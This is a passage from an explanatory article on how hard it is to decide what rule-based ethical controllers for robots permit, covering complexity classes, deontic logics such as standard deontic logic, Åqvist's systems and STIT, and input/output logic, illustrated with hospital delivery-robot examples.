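# How hard it is to decide what a rule-based ethical controller permits

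## What is decided, and how its difficulty is measured

A rule-based ethical controller is a component that permits or blocks an artificial agent's actions by applying explicit written norms. The norms form a normative rule set, which is a finite set of formally written obligations, prohibitions and permissions, many of them conditional. An early design was the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech proposed for autonomous weapons. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes it as a separate module that had to keep any use of lethal force proportionate and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues wrapped a controller around a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes through diet and exercise, in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026).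 The controller has nine rules of the form "if … then … unless …". One of them requires the robot to show the next exercise after a minute's rest, unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case the robot must encourage the patient to finish.

Two branches of computer science address how much computation such decisions need. Computability theory studies whether any algorithm can solve a problem, and complexity theory studies how much time and memory the best algorithm needs. Both require an exact statement of the problem, and "is this action ethical under the rules?" covers several problems.

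Take a robot that delivers blood in a hospital under four norms:

1. The robot must not enter a ward during quiet hours.
2. If the robot carries urgent blood for a ward, it must enter that ward.
3. If the robot has broken norm 1, it must report the entry to the nurse in charge.
4. The robot may use the staff lift when it carries blood.

Norms 1 and 2 conflict whenever a ward needs urgent blood during quiet hours, and the set does not rank one above the other. Norm 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning it applies once another obligation has been violated.

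### Four problems

The *rule query* is the problem of deciding whether a rule set makes an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a given situation. An example is whether a robot carrying urgent blood may enter a ward at two in the morning. The care robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) has a module for such queries, which tests each candidate action against a pre-programmed rule set and records which rules the action would violate.

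A *plan check* decides whether a given sequence of actions, such as "load the blood, take the staff lift, enter the ward, report to the nurse", complies with the rules. If every action has one predictable effect and the starting situation is certain, a computer can simulate the sequence step by step and check the rules along the way. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) works through an example with another blood-delivery robot. When a person blocks its path, the robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. If safety is ranked first, courtesy second and prompt delivery last, the robot asks. If the delivery is urgent and promptness is therefore ranked above courtesy, the robot sounds the horn, though never near the theatre. Comparing two such plans takes little computation,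 even when the values concern whole stretches of time ("never do anything dangerous").

*Compliant-plan search* asks whether any plan reaches the goal without breaking the rules, when no sequence of actions is given. In the blocked corridor, no plan does if the robot must avoid both danger and annoyance and also arrive without delay. The work of trying every plan grows quickly with plan length. A robot with five available actions has 25 two-step plans and nearly ten million ten-step plans.

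*Controller verification* is the problem of deciding whether a given controller program complies in every situation it can meet. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) reports such a check on a governor that used Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to rank candidate tasks, preferring, for example, the task that kept a human further from danger. The researchers placed the governor alone in an artificial environment that supplied every possible combination of annotations on the candidate tasks. The number of combinations was finite, so the check could cover the governor's ranking completely, but it could not show whether the robot's simulator would annotate real tasks correctly.

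### Two senses of "permitted"

No norm mentions the visitors' lift, so whether the delivery robot may use it depends on the kind of permission. *Weak permission* (also called negative permission) covers any action the rules do not forbid, so the robot has weak permission to use the lift. *Strong permission* (positive permission) requires a permissive norm that supports the action. The robot lacks strong permission here because norm 4 covers only the staff lift. Input/output logic, a formal theory of conditional norms, defines both notions exactly.

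The choice matters most where norms conflict. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a park with one rule that forbids vehicles to enter and another that requires entry in an emergency. If no ranking resolves the conflict, the paper's logic derives neither the prohibition nor the obligation, so both entering and staying out are weakly permitted. The delivery robot at the ward door is in the same position. A controller built on weak permission would let it go in or wait outside with the blood. Norm 3 would not apply in either case, because the logic never derives the prohibition that the robot would have to break. A controller that required strong permission would keep the robot out, because no permissive norm covers entry.

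Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, treat the same choice as a default that the designer must set. Suppose a patient has told an AI agent only, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking." Under what they call prohibitive closure, the agent must not share any other medical information. Under permissive closure, which corresponds to weak permission, the agent may share all of it. They consider the prohibitive default more reasonable for sensitive acts such as disclosing personal data, and the permissive one more reasonable for simple acts such as walking or sitting.

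Designers can also remove the conflict by rewriting the rules. In De Sanctis and colleagues' format, the last "unless" clause whose condition holds takes priority. Norms 1 and 2 would become "if it is quiet hours then stay out, unless the robot carries urgent blood, in which case enter", and the controller could answer the query in a single pass over the clauses.

### Decidability and the halting problem

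A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. The rule query for the four norms is decidable because a program only has to look up a few facts and apply the designer's policy for conflicts.

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Running the program doesn't always settle the question, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual proof. Suppose that a procedure H always decides correctly. We could then build a program q that takes any program p as input and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text. If H outputs yes, q loops forever. If H outputs no, q stops. When q is run on its own text, it therefore halts exactly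 when it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

Stephen Kleene gave this argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the problem nor the argument there. Turing did prove that no algorithm can decide whether a given program will ever print a given symbol. If printing that symbol is replaced with issuing a forbidden command, it follows that no algorithm can determine for every control program whether it will ever issue such a command. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

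The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, and it assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. Many individual programs are easy to verify. A controller with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ memory states, so a checker can in principle go through all of them. Model checking does this in practice by exploring every reachable state of a system model to test whether a stated property holds, but 2ⁿ can be too large for the search to finish.

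### Complexity classes, reductions and completeness

Complexity theorists count the elementary steps, or the units of memory, that an algorithm needs on the hardest input of each size. The *worst-case complexity* is how that number grows with input size. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, a problem is usually considered feasible if the growth is no faster than a polynomial such as *n*² or *n*³, and has traditionally been considered intractable if the growth is exponential, such as 2ⁿ.

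*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates exponential growth with a salad bar. Thirty ingredients allow 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 different salads, and a person judging one per second would need about 34 years to judge them all. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a hospital produce about as many situations for a controller. A computer that checks a billion situations per second would need about one second for 30 facts, about 37 years for 60 (the paper's figure of 37 billion years is a mistake), and about 39 billion years for 90.

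Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using *reductions*, which are fast translations that turn every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a given logical formula true. Any formula φ about the hospital can be translated into two norms, "if φ holds, the robot must enter" and "the robot must not enter". These norms clash in some situation exactly when φ can be true. A fast clash detector would therefore give us a fast SAT solver, so detecting clashes is at least as hard as SAT. To show that a new problem is hard, theorists translate a known hard problem *into* it, a direction that is easy to get backwards.

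A problem is *complete* for a class if it is in the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. The table gives the main classes with an example of each. Throughout the table, the conditions of norms may combine "and", "or" and "not" in any way.

| Class | Defining property | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time | Does a norm's condition hold in this fully described situation? |
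| NP | Every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Is there a situation in which these two norms clash? |
| coNP | Every "no" has such a certificate | Are these two norms free of clashes in every situation? |
| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᴾ) | "Yes" means that some short *y* passes a polynomial-time test against every short *z* | Can the hospital set the robot's options so that no situation produces a clash? |
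| PSPACE | An algorithm solves the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Does any compliant plan reach the goal? |
| EXPTIME | An algorithm solves the problem in exponential time | Does this control program issue a forbidden command within *t* steps? |
| NEXPTIME | Every "yes" has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time | Does any stream of sensor readings make the program do so within *t* steps? |

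Each of these questions except the example for P is complete for its class. For NP, the certificate is a situation in which the norms clash. Such a situation may be hard to find, but once it is found, the clash is quick to confirm. For coNP, the same situation is a counterexample to the claim that the norms never clash. At the second level, a proposed setting of the options must still be tested against every situation.

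Compliant plans can be very long. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million possible states, and even the shortest compliant plan may pass through a large share of them, so a plan is not in general a short certificate. Compliant-plan search is still in PSPACE, because an algorithm can guess one action at a time, keep only the current state and a step counter, and give up once the count exceeds the number of states. Walter Savitch showed in 1970 that an algorithm can solve the same problem without guessing, using at most the square of the memory. To prove that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, Grandi and colleagues reduce ordinary robot planning to it, a problem Tom Bylander had shown to be PSPACE-complete in 1994. If the hospital accepts only plans of, say, at most *n* steps for *n* facts, a plan becomes a short certificate that a plan check can confirm, and the problem is in NP.

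In the last two rows of the table, *t* is written in decimal. Each extra digit multiplies the number of steps to simulate by ten, so the running time grows exponentially with the length of the input.

P is contained in both NP and coNP, and both of these are contained in Σ₂ᴾ. Σ₂ᴾ is contained in PSPACE, PSPACE in EXPTIME, and EXPTIME in NEXPTIME. Mathematicians have proved few of these containments strict, but they know that P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME and that NP is strictly smaller than NEXPTIME.

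### What a completeness result leaves open

An NP-complete problem is intractable only if P and NP differ, and whether they do was still an open question in early December 2026. Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026). He believes that the classes differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) mentions announced solutions only for the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. If P equalled NP, every problem in the polynomial hierarchy would be solvable in polynomial time, but PSPACE-complete problems might still not be. Problems complete for EXPTIME or NEXPTIME have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether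 or not P equals NP.

The classification also depends on what counts as the input. Compliant-plan search is PSPACE-complete when the input is a compact list of facts and actions. If the input is instead a complete map of all the states and the moves between them, ordinary graph search solves it in time polynomial in the size of the map. The map may be exponentially larger than the list, even though both describe the same robot and hospital. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (Nguyen, 2026) gives a subtler example involving width, which measures roughly how many facts a certain planning method must consider together. For tasks that come with their unique optimal plan, testing whether the width is at most *k* is coNP-complete when *k* is a fixed number and Σ₂ᴾ-complete when *k* is part of the input. Similarly, the problem is easier for a hospital that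 fixes its four norms and varies only the situation than for one whose rule set can grow without limit.

Completeness also describes the hardest inputs, which may be rare in practice. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that many planning systems work well even though planning is PSPACE-complete, and cites Bylander's explanation that they exploit features of their particular domains. SAT solvers also often work well in practice. Fortnow notes that P could differ from NP while such solvers handle the problems people care about, and that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. Membership in P does not guarantee a practical algorithm, since one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial. For small controllers, measured running time is more informative than the complexity class. De Sanctis and colleagues found that their nine rules added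 negligible execution time, both in simulation and on a real robot.

Stenseke concludes from a survey of intractable and undecidable problems in ethics that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is fair if "perfect" means an exact answer to every input. A hospital could accept less, such as a controller that answers the usual queries exactly and blocks the action whenever it runs out of time. But blocking is a safe default only for prohibitions. A robot that stops at the ward door because its controller timed out has still failed to deliver the blood, as norm 2 requires it to do.

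## Robot reasoners built on modal deontic logic

Deontic logic is the branch of symbolic logic that studies notions such as obligation, permission and prohibition. These three are enough for a component that permits or blocks actions, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists others, such as supererogation (going beyond the call of duty). *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes building such a component around a theorem prover. Robots would perform only actions that the prover can show to be permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans.

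Under this proposal, human overseers first choose an ethical code, and engineers translate it into formulas. They add general truths about the world (if one moment is later than a second, and the second later than a third, the first is later than the third) and facts about the site, such as the hospital's floor plan. The prover then looks for a proof that a candidate action is permissible. If it reaches no verdict, the robot pauses while humans use software to query the prover themselves and settle the matter. The amount of computation the proof search takes depends almost entirely on the choice of logic.

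### The two-robot hospital

Bringsjord and his co-authors illustrate the method with an example set in an intensive care unit. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but needs a very costly drug for extreme pain. R1 could end H1's life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and R2 could delay H2's drug to save the hospital money. The overseers have four candidate codes and check whether each implies the best outcome, in which H1 stays on life support and H2 gets the drug on time.

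| Code | What it requires | Does it imply the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ought to end life support | No |
| J* | Everything in J, and R2 ought to delay the drug | No |
| O | R2 ought to see that the drug is not delayed | No |
| O* | Everything in O, and R1 ought to see that life support continues | Yes |

The proof for O* is short. O* contains O, so R2 ought to ensure that the drug is not delayed, and O* adds that R1 ought to ensure that life support continues. A further premise is that the robots meet their "stringent" obligations. Both robots therefore do as they ought, which is by definition the best outcome.

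The proof relies heavily on the premise about stringent obligations. An obligation is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it has the obligation. In the example's logic, every obligation is stringent, because an agent's obligations at a given moment are already settled and the logic counts whatever is settled as obligatory. The premise therefore assumes, in effect, that the robots do everything they ought to do. The prover establishes that O* has good consequences if the robots meet their obligations, but not whether their software ensures that they do.

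Three of the four answers are "no", which is generally harder to establish than "yes". An hour-long search that finds no proof does not show that none exists. As Bringsjord and colleagues explain, a "no" needs a countermodel, a situation where the premises hold and the conclusion fails. It is easy to find one for code O, in which R2 delivers the drug and R1 ends life support, which O does not address. Any off-the-shelf prover can handle so few formulas. For larger codes, overseers can count on getting a "no" only if the logic is decidable.

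### Standard deontic logic

The simplest candidate is standard deontic logic, which modal logicians call KD. It adds to ordinary propositional logic an operator O, where O*p* reads "it ought to be that *p*". A model of the logic consists of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and assigns to each world a non-empty set of worlds that are ideal from its standpoint. O*p* is true at a world if *p* holds in all of its ideal worlds. Permission is the dual of obligation: P*p* abbreviates ¬O¬*p*, and is true if *p* holds in at least one ideal world. Two axioms govern the operator:

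- K: if it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and it ought to be that *p*, then it ought to be that *q*.
- D: if it ought to be that *p*, then it is not the case that it ought to be that not-*p*.

Axiom D holds because the set of ideal worlds is never empty. A further rule makes every theorem obligatory. Furbach (2015) used this logic in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* to model ethical codes for groups of agents, and proved properties of the codes with Hyper, a fast general-purpose theorem prover.

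Even when permission is defined as the absence of a contrary obligation, requiring a robot to prove that an action is permitted is stricter than weak permission, which allows anything that is not prohibited. For example, a delivery robot whose norms do not cover the visitors' lift cannot prove that it may use the lift, so it stays out. If it could act whenever no prohibition was provable, it could use the lift, but its prover would first have to establish that no proof of a prohibition exists.

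A rule set implies that an action is obligatory exactly when no model makes the rules true and the obligation false. Answering the rule query therefore means testing satisfiability, which is whether some model makes a given formula true. Satisfiability in KD is PSPACE-complete. Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that the problem is PSPACE-hard for every modal logic between K (which lacks axiom D) and the stronger logic S4, a range that includes KD.

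The difficulty comes from nesting operators. The formula P*p* ∧ P¬*p* requires two ideal worlds, one where *p* is true and one where it is false. If a formula imposes a similar requirement at each of those worlds, and so on for *n* levels, every model of it contains a tree with 2ⁿ branches, although the formula stays short. Such trees can represent statements of the form "for every value of *x* there is a value of *y* such that…", with one level of the tree for each variable. Deciding whether such statements are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. But an algorithm can explore one branch, erase it and go on to the next, so it needs only polynomial memory.

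If designers limit the nesting to a fixed depth *d*, the tree for a formula with *m* symbols needs only on the order of *m*ᵈ worlds, because each world needs at most one ideal world for each permission in the formula. This is polynomial in *m*, so the model can serve as a short certificate. Satisfiability is then NP-complete, as Joseph Halpern showed for closely related logics in 1995, and the rule query is coNP-complete. Hospital rules seldom need deep nesting, and none of the delivery robot's four norms puts one obligation inside another, so the PSPACE result has little bearing on a controller of this kind.

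### Chisholm's example

Standard deontic logic has a more serious defect, which Roderick Chisholm pointed out in 1963. Bringsjord and colleagues list it among the threats to their own method, since humans will fail in their duties even if robots never do. Their version concerns a surgeon called Jones:

1. Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation: O*s*.
2. It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient that he will: O(*s* → *t*).
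3. If Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will: ¬*s* → O¬*t*.
4. Jones does not operate: ¬*s*.

The situation is ordinary, but the formulas contradict each other. The first two give O*t* by axiom K, so Jones ought to tell the patient. The last two give O¬*t*, so he ought not to. Under axiom D, these two obligations cannot both hold.

Giving both conditionals the same form does not help. If the second premise becomes *s* → O*t*, it follows trivially from the fact that Jones does not operate. If the third becomes O(¬*s* → ¬*t*), it follows from the first. In either case one premise becomes redundant, although the four English sentences are independent.

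The contradiction is dangerous in a controller because, in classical logic, a contradiction implies everything. Once Jones has failed to operate, the prover can derive that any action is permissible, including ending H1's life support. The delivery robot could have the same problem. Its third norm, a contrary-to-duty obligation, requires it to report an entry during quiet hours. Suppose the hospital adds the norm "It ought to be that, if the robot stays out, it files no such report." Once the robot enters a ward in quiet hours, the rules imply both that it ought to report and that it ought not to.

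### Obligation as a ranking of worlds

One remedy is to make the condition part of the obligation. Bengt Hansson introduced the idea in 1969, and Lennart Åqvist developed it into a family of logics. They write ○(*q* | *p*) for "*q* is obligatory if *p* holds". A model ranks possible worlds from better to worse, and ○(*q* | *p*) is true if *q* holds in all the best of the worlds where *p* holds. A world is among the best if no other world where *p* holds is strictly better. Input/output logic instead treats norms as pairs of a condition and a consequence.

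Jones's case is now consistent. The worlds where he operates and tells the patient rank highest, those where he does neither rank second, and all others rank below. He operates in the best worlds overall, tells the patient in the best worlds where he operates, and does not tell the patient in the best worlds where he does not operate. Telling is therefore obligatory given no information and forbidden given that he does not operate. The two statements do not conflict because they concern different sets of worlds.

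Åqvist's original three systems are E, F and G, and later work added F+(CM). They differ in what they require of the ranking. The table gives the requirements for models with finitely many worlds.

| System | Requirement on the ranking | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| E | None | "Better than" can run in a circle, which may leave no best world, and then contradictory obligations hold |
| F | No circles | A condition that can be true never produces contradictory obligations |
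| F+(CM) | Transitive: if *a* is at least as good as *b*, and *b* as *c*, then *a* is at least as good as *c* | If *p* makes both *q* and *r* obligatory, then *p* and *q* together make *r* obligatory |
| G | Transitive, and any two worlds are comparable | If *p* makes *r* obligatory and permits *q*, then *p* and *q* together make *r* obligatory |

The weaker systems matter because philosophers dispute whether "better than" is always transitive. All four systems allow exceptions, since an obligation that holds given *p* can lapse when more facts are added. Given the rules "stay out in quiet hours" and "enter if a ward needs urgent blood", none of them derives a verdict for a ward that needs urgent blood in quiet hours. But irrelevant facts can also block a conclusion. E and F do not derive that the robot must stay out in quiet hours on a Tuesday. G does, provided the rules also state that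 quiet hours can fall on a Tuesday.

Until recently, the exact complexity of F was unknown. *Dyadic obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2024) gave E a proof system that also produces countermodels, and similar systems gave good bounds for F+(CM) and G. The best known algorithm for F, however, was nondeterministic and could still take exponential time. *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics* (Rozplokhas, 2024) proved that deciding whether a formula is a theorem is coNP-complete for E, F, F+(CM) and G.

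The proof shows that every non-theorem has a small countermodel. The construction starts with any countermodel, possibly infinite, and keeps one world where the formula fails, plus one witness for each obligation or necessity in the formula that is false in the model. Some of these worlds were not the best of their kind in the original model, because better worlds ranked above them. For each condition in the formula that such a better world satisfied, the construction keeps one example and places it above. The added worlds need better worlds of their own, which come from a shared pool. In E, the pool is three copies of the same set of worlds, ranked in a circle. F forbids circles, so Rozplokhas instead builds a chain by repeatedly choosing a best world among those that satisfy some condition not yet covered. The number of worlds grows at most with the square of the formula's length, so the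 countermodel is a certificate that an algorithm can check quickly.

The theorem applies to single formulas, but it covers the rule query because a finite rule set can be written as one formula: "if all these rules hold, then this action is obligatory". It does not extend to infinite sets of premises, which finite models cannot characterise. The hardness proof uses only formulas without deontic operators. In the worst case, then, reasoning about conditional obligations in these systems is no harder than ordinary propositional reasoning, up to a polynomial factor.

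That makes Åqvist's logics easier to decide than standard deontic logic, unless PSPACE equals coNP, even though they handle Chisholm's example and place no limit on nesting. They are easier because all worlds share one ranking. An obligation is therefore true either at every world or at none, so nesting one obligation inside another never requires a new layer of worlds.

Because the countermodels are small, a SAT solver can also search for them. Rozplokhas translates "this formula has a countermodel of the required size" into propositional logic, with one variable for whether each world is at least as good as each other world, and one for each combination of a world and a part of the formula. The delivery robot's four norms and one query contain five conditional obligations, counting a permission as a negated obligation. For F+(CM), the bound is then at most 60 worlds. With 60 worlds, requiring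 the ranking to be transitive takes 60³ = 216,000 short clauses, which a current SAT solver can handle.

### Agents who see to it

Standard deontic logic and Åqvist's systems do not represent agents, so "It ought to be that H1 stays on life support" leaves open whether the duty falls on R1, R2 or a nurse. The hospital example therefore uses STIT, a logic of "seeing to it that" which the philosopher Nuel Belnap and colleagues developed to analyse choice.

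At any moment, many courses of events, called histories, are still possible. Each agent's choices divide these histories into separate groups, and choosing confines the future to one group. The formula [R1]*p*, "R1 sees to it that *p*", is true if *p* holds in every history that R1's current choice leaves open, whatever the other agents do. The formula □*p*, "*p* is settled", is true if *p* holds in all histories through that moment. The agents' choices must be independent, meaning that every combination of choices leaves at least one history open. With two robots, the possibilities form a grid in which R1 picks the row and R2 the column.

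John Horty added obligations to this framework in 2001. His logic assigns a value to each history and compares choices by dominance. One choice dominates another if its results are at least as good whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not true. When an agent has finitely many choices, it ought to see to it that *p* if every undominated choice guarantees *p*.

In Horty's logic, an agent's obligation to see to it that *p* differs from the claim that it ought to be that the agent sees to it that *p*. Suppose the delivery robot can take a short corridor or a long one. The short corridor gets the blood there in two minutes if a porter keeps it clear, and not at all otherwise. The long one always takes five minutes. In the best history the robot takes the short corridor, so it ought to be that the robot takes it. But neither choice dominates the other, since which is better depends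 on the porter, so the robot is not obliged to take the short corridor.

Yuko Murakami gave a complete set of axioms for this logic in 2004 and proved it decidable by showing that every formula that can be true is true in some finite model. An algorithm can therefore answer every query in the hospital example, but the software that Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello described in 2005 did not include such an algorithm. They had encoded the logic's proof rules in Athena, a system for writing and checking proofs. Lyon and van Berkel say in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) that this left open how to guarantee that a proof search stops and how to explain a failed search.

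Lyon and van Berkel give the first proof-search procedure for Horty's logic that always terminates. It starts from the formula being tested and applies the proof rules backwards, keeping track of which statements must hold at which worlds. A loop check detects when the search is repeating itself. The procedure ends with either a proof or a countermodel, and both can serve as explanations.

Lyon and van Berkel apply their method to three tasks: finding an agent's duties in a given situation, checking whether a choice it is considering complies with them, and checking whether it can still fulfil all of them together. Their running example is a cyclist in London who is obliged to ride on the left, is able to, and chooses not to. They acknowledge that such methods may not suit decisions a machine must make quickly. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's model checker, which grew out of work on self-driving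 cars, has an easier task because it receives the model as input and only tests whether an obligation holds in it.

Decidable problems can differ greatly in how much computation they require. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) shows that satisfiability for STIT without obligations or operators for time is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more.

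With one agent, every satisfiable formula has a model whose size is at most quadratic in the formula's length. With two agents, the grid of rows and columns makes the language much more expressive. Balbiani and colleagues show that "settled" then becomes redundant, because *p* is settled exactly when one agent sees to it that the other sees to it that *p*. The remaining logic is S5 × S5, a known logic of two-dimensional grids, whose formulas can force exponentially large grids that encode exponentially long computations. Maarten Marx proved in 1999 that this logic is NEXPTIME-hard. The matching upper bound comes from merging worlds that agree on every part of the formula, which leaves at most 2ⁿ worlds for a formula of length *n*.

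Horty's logic is at least as hard to decide as plain STIT, because the two coincide on formulas without obligations when every history has the same value. A query language with two robots therefore has no polynomial-time decision procedure. This may matter little for a small ethical code like the one in the hospital example, where each of the four queries takes only a few steps. But a designer of general software for this logic cannot promise that every query will be feasible to answer.

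### Duties of groups

Some duties belong to several agents together. If two robots must lift a patient whom neither can lift alone, the code needs a formula such as [{R1, R2}]*p*, which means "R1 and R2 together see to it that *p*". This is true if *p* holds in every history compatible with both robots' current choices. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) proved in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* that adding such formulas for all groups makes satisfiability undecidable when there are three or more agents, even without obligations or operators for time.

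With three agents, the grid becomes a three-dimensional block of cells that has one axis for each agent's choice. "R1 sees to it that *p*" fixes one coordinate and requires *p* throughout a flat slice of the block. "R2 and R3 together see to it that *p*" fixes two coordinates and requires *p* only along a line on which R1's choice varies. Formulas about lines in all three directions can describe the block in much finer detail than formulas about slices. They give the language the expressive power of S5 × S5 × S5, which Roger Maddux had proved undecidable.

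In their reduction, Herzig and Schwarzentruber replace the grid logic's operator for each direction with "everyone except this agent sees to it that" and add a clause stating that the joint choice of all agents determines every basic fact. The translated formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is. With only two agents, "everyone except R1" is R2, so individual agents' choices already correspond to lines in the grid, and the problem stays decidable.

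A prover for group STIT can still find a proof whenever one exists, because the truth conditions translate into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". But no algorithm can always tell when a formula has no proof. Even a search through all finite countermodels would miss formulas that have only infinite ones. Ágnes Kurucz found a formula with only four basic propositions that is true in infinite models but in no finite one.

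Restricting the nesting of operators makes standard deontic logic more tractable, but it is not enough here. *STIT is dangerously undecidable* (Schwarzentruber and Semmling, 2014) studies formulas with at most two levels of operators, such as "it is possible that this group sees to it that *p*". If the language allows denying that something is possible, or denying that a group sees to something, but not both, satisfiability is NP-complete for any fixed number of agents. If it allows both, satisfiability is undecidable when there are more than three agents. An ethical code would naturally use both, for example to say that R1 did not see to an outcome and could not have done so.

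Limiting which groups count is more promising. Herzig and Schwarzentruber report that satisfiability is NP-complete if the groups form a chain, each containing the one before, such as R1, then R1 with R2, then all three robots. They conjecture that the difficulty generally depends on how the groups overlap. Khaitovich (2023) notes in *Fixing Group STIT* that the logic is decidable if the collection of groups is small enough, and that there is also a philosophical case for the restriction, since not every set of agents acts as a collective. A hospital could apply this restriction by naming only the teams that share duties. Another option is coalition logic, which expresses what a group can achieve but not what it is doing. Its satisfiability problem is PSPACE-complete.

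### Quantifiers and the deontic cognitive event calculus

All the logics so far are propositional, so a rule for every patient has to be written out patient by patient. Asimov's first law, that a robot may not harm a human being, covers all robots, all humans and all kinds of harm. Bringsjord and colleagues formalise its first half roughly as "for every robot *x*, every human *y* and every state of affairs *p*, if *p* would injure *y*, then *x* ought to see to it that not-*p*". They acknowledge that this requires a more expressive logic than the one in their hospital example.

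Bringsjord's group later developed the deontic cognitive event calculus. It combines first-order logic with a formalism for events and their effects over time, and adds operators for what agents know, believe, intend and ought to do. The group has used it to formalise psychological cases such as giving in to temptation against one's own moral principles. Slides by Bringsjord and Giancola, *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, place the calculus third of four layers of ethical reasoning for a robot. The top layer extends it with elements of conditional logic.

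Validity in such a calculus is undecidable because the calculus contains first-order logic, whatever ethical principles it encodes. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide which formulas of first-order logic are valid, and an algorithm that decided validity for the whole calculus would also decide it for that part. As with group STIT, a search can find a proof when one exists, but no general method can tell whether a search that hasn't yet found a proof ever will.

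A hospital can make the problem decidable by fixing a finite list of people, rooms and drugs, and replacing each "for all" with a separate rule for every item. But the number of rules grows fast. A rule with three variables, each ranging over 200 people, becomes 200³ = 8,000,000 rules. The quantifier over states of affairs in Asimov's law is harder to remove, because nobody can list in advance every state of affairs that might injure someone.

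In their 2006 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues concede that proof search in expressive logics will take a lot of time, but reply that ethical codes are small. They estimate that the code, the background truths and the facts about the site would total at most about four million formulas, and say that existing systems could already reason over that many fast enough. They also point to the steady progress of first-order provers in annual competitions, and recommend translating deontic formulas into first-order logic to benefit from it.

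This is a reasonable answer to the worry about speed on typical queries, but it does not address undecidability, which does not depend on the number of formulas. For some fixed, finite sets of first-order axioms, no algorithm can decide what follows from them. The proposal's real safeguard is the rule that a robot without a verdict stops and consults humans. That is safe for R1, but R2 has the same problem as the delivery robot that times out at the ward door. While R2 waits for a proof that it may give H2 the drug, it violates code O* by delaying the drug.

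## Conditional norms in input/output logic

The modal logics discussed so far treat "the robot ought to report the entry" as a statement that is true or false in a model. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000 to avoid this. In *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2003), they argue that people can respect or violate a norm, or judge it by another norm, but that it makes no sense to call a norm true or false. Yet deontic logicians routinely join norms with "and", "or" and "not", as if norms were statements.

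In input/output logic, a conditional norm is a pair (*a*, *x*), read as "if *a* holds, *x* is obligatory". The condition *a* and the obligation *x* are ordinary propositional formulas, but the pair itself is not a formula. The delivery robot's first norm becomes (quiet hours, ¬enter). An unconditional norm has a tautology, written ⊤, as its condition. A rule set turns facts (the input) into obligations (the output). Logic only prepares the input and unpacks the output, a role Makinson and van der Torre compare to that of a secretarial assistant.

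Input/output logic keeps facts and obligations apart, so a norm can be violated without causing a contradiction. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, gives the example of a norm against killing in a situation where someone has killed. If the norm were the implication "⊤ → no killing", it would contradict the facts, and every statement would follow. In input/output logic, the killing appears only in the input and the prohibition only in the output.

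### Four output operators

Makinson and van der Torre define four ways to compute the output from a set of norms *N* and an input *A*. Cn(*A*) is the set of logical consequences of *A*, and *N*(*A*) is the set of obligations whose conditions are in *A*. A complete set fully describes a situation by settling every formula, though the set of all formulas also counts as complete.

- *Simple-minded output*, out₁(*N*, *A*) = Cn(*N*(Cn(*A*))), applies every norm whose condition follows from the input.
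- *Basic output*, out₂, adds reasoning by cases. It contains what belongs to Cn(*N*(*V*)) for every complete set *V* that includes *A*.
- *Reusable output*, out₃, lets obligations trigger further norms. It contains what belongs to Cn(*N*(*B*)) for every set *B* that includes *A*, *N*(*B*) and all of *B*'s own consequences.
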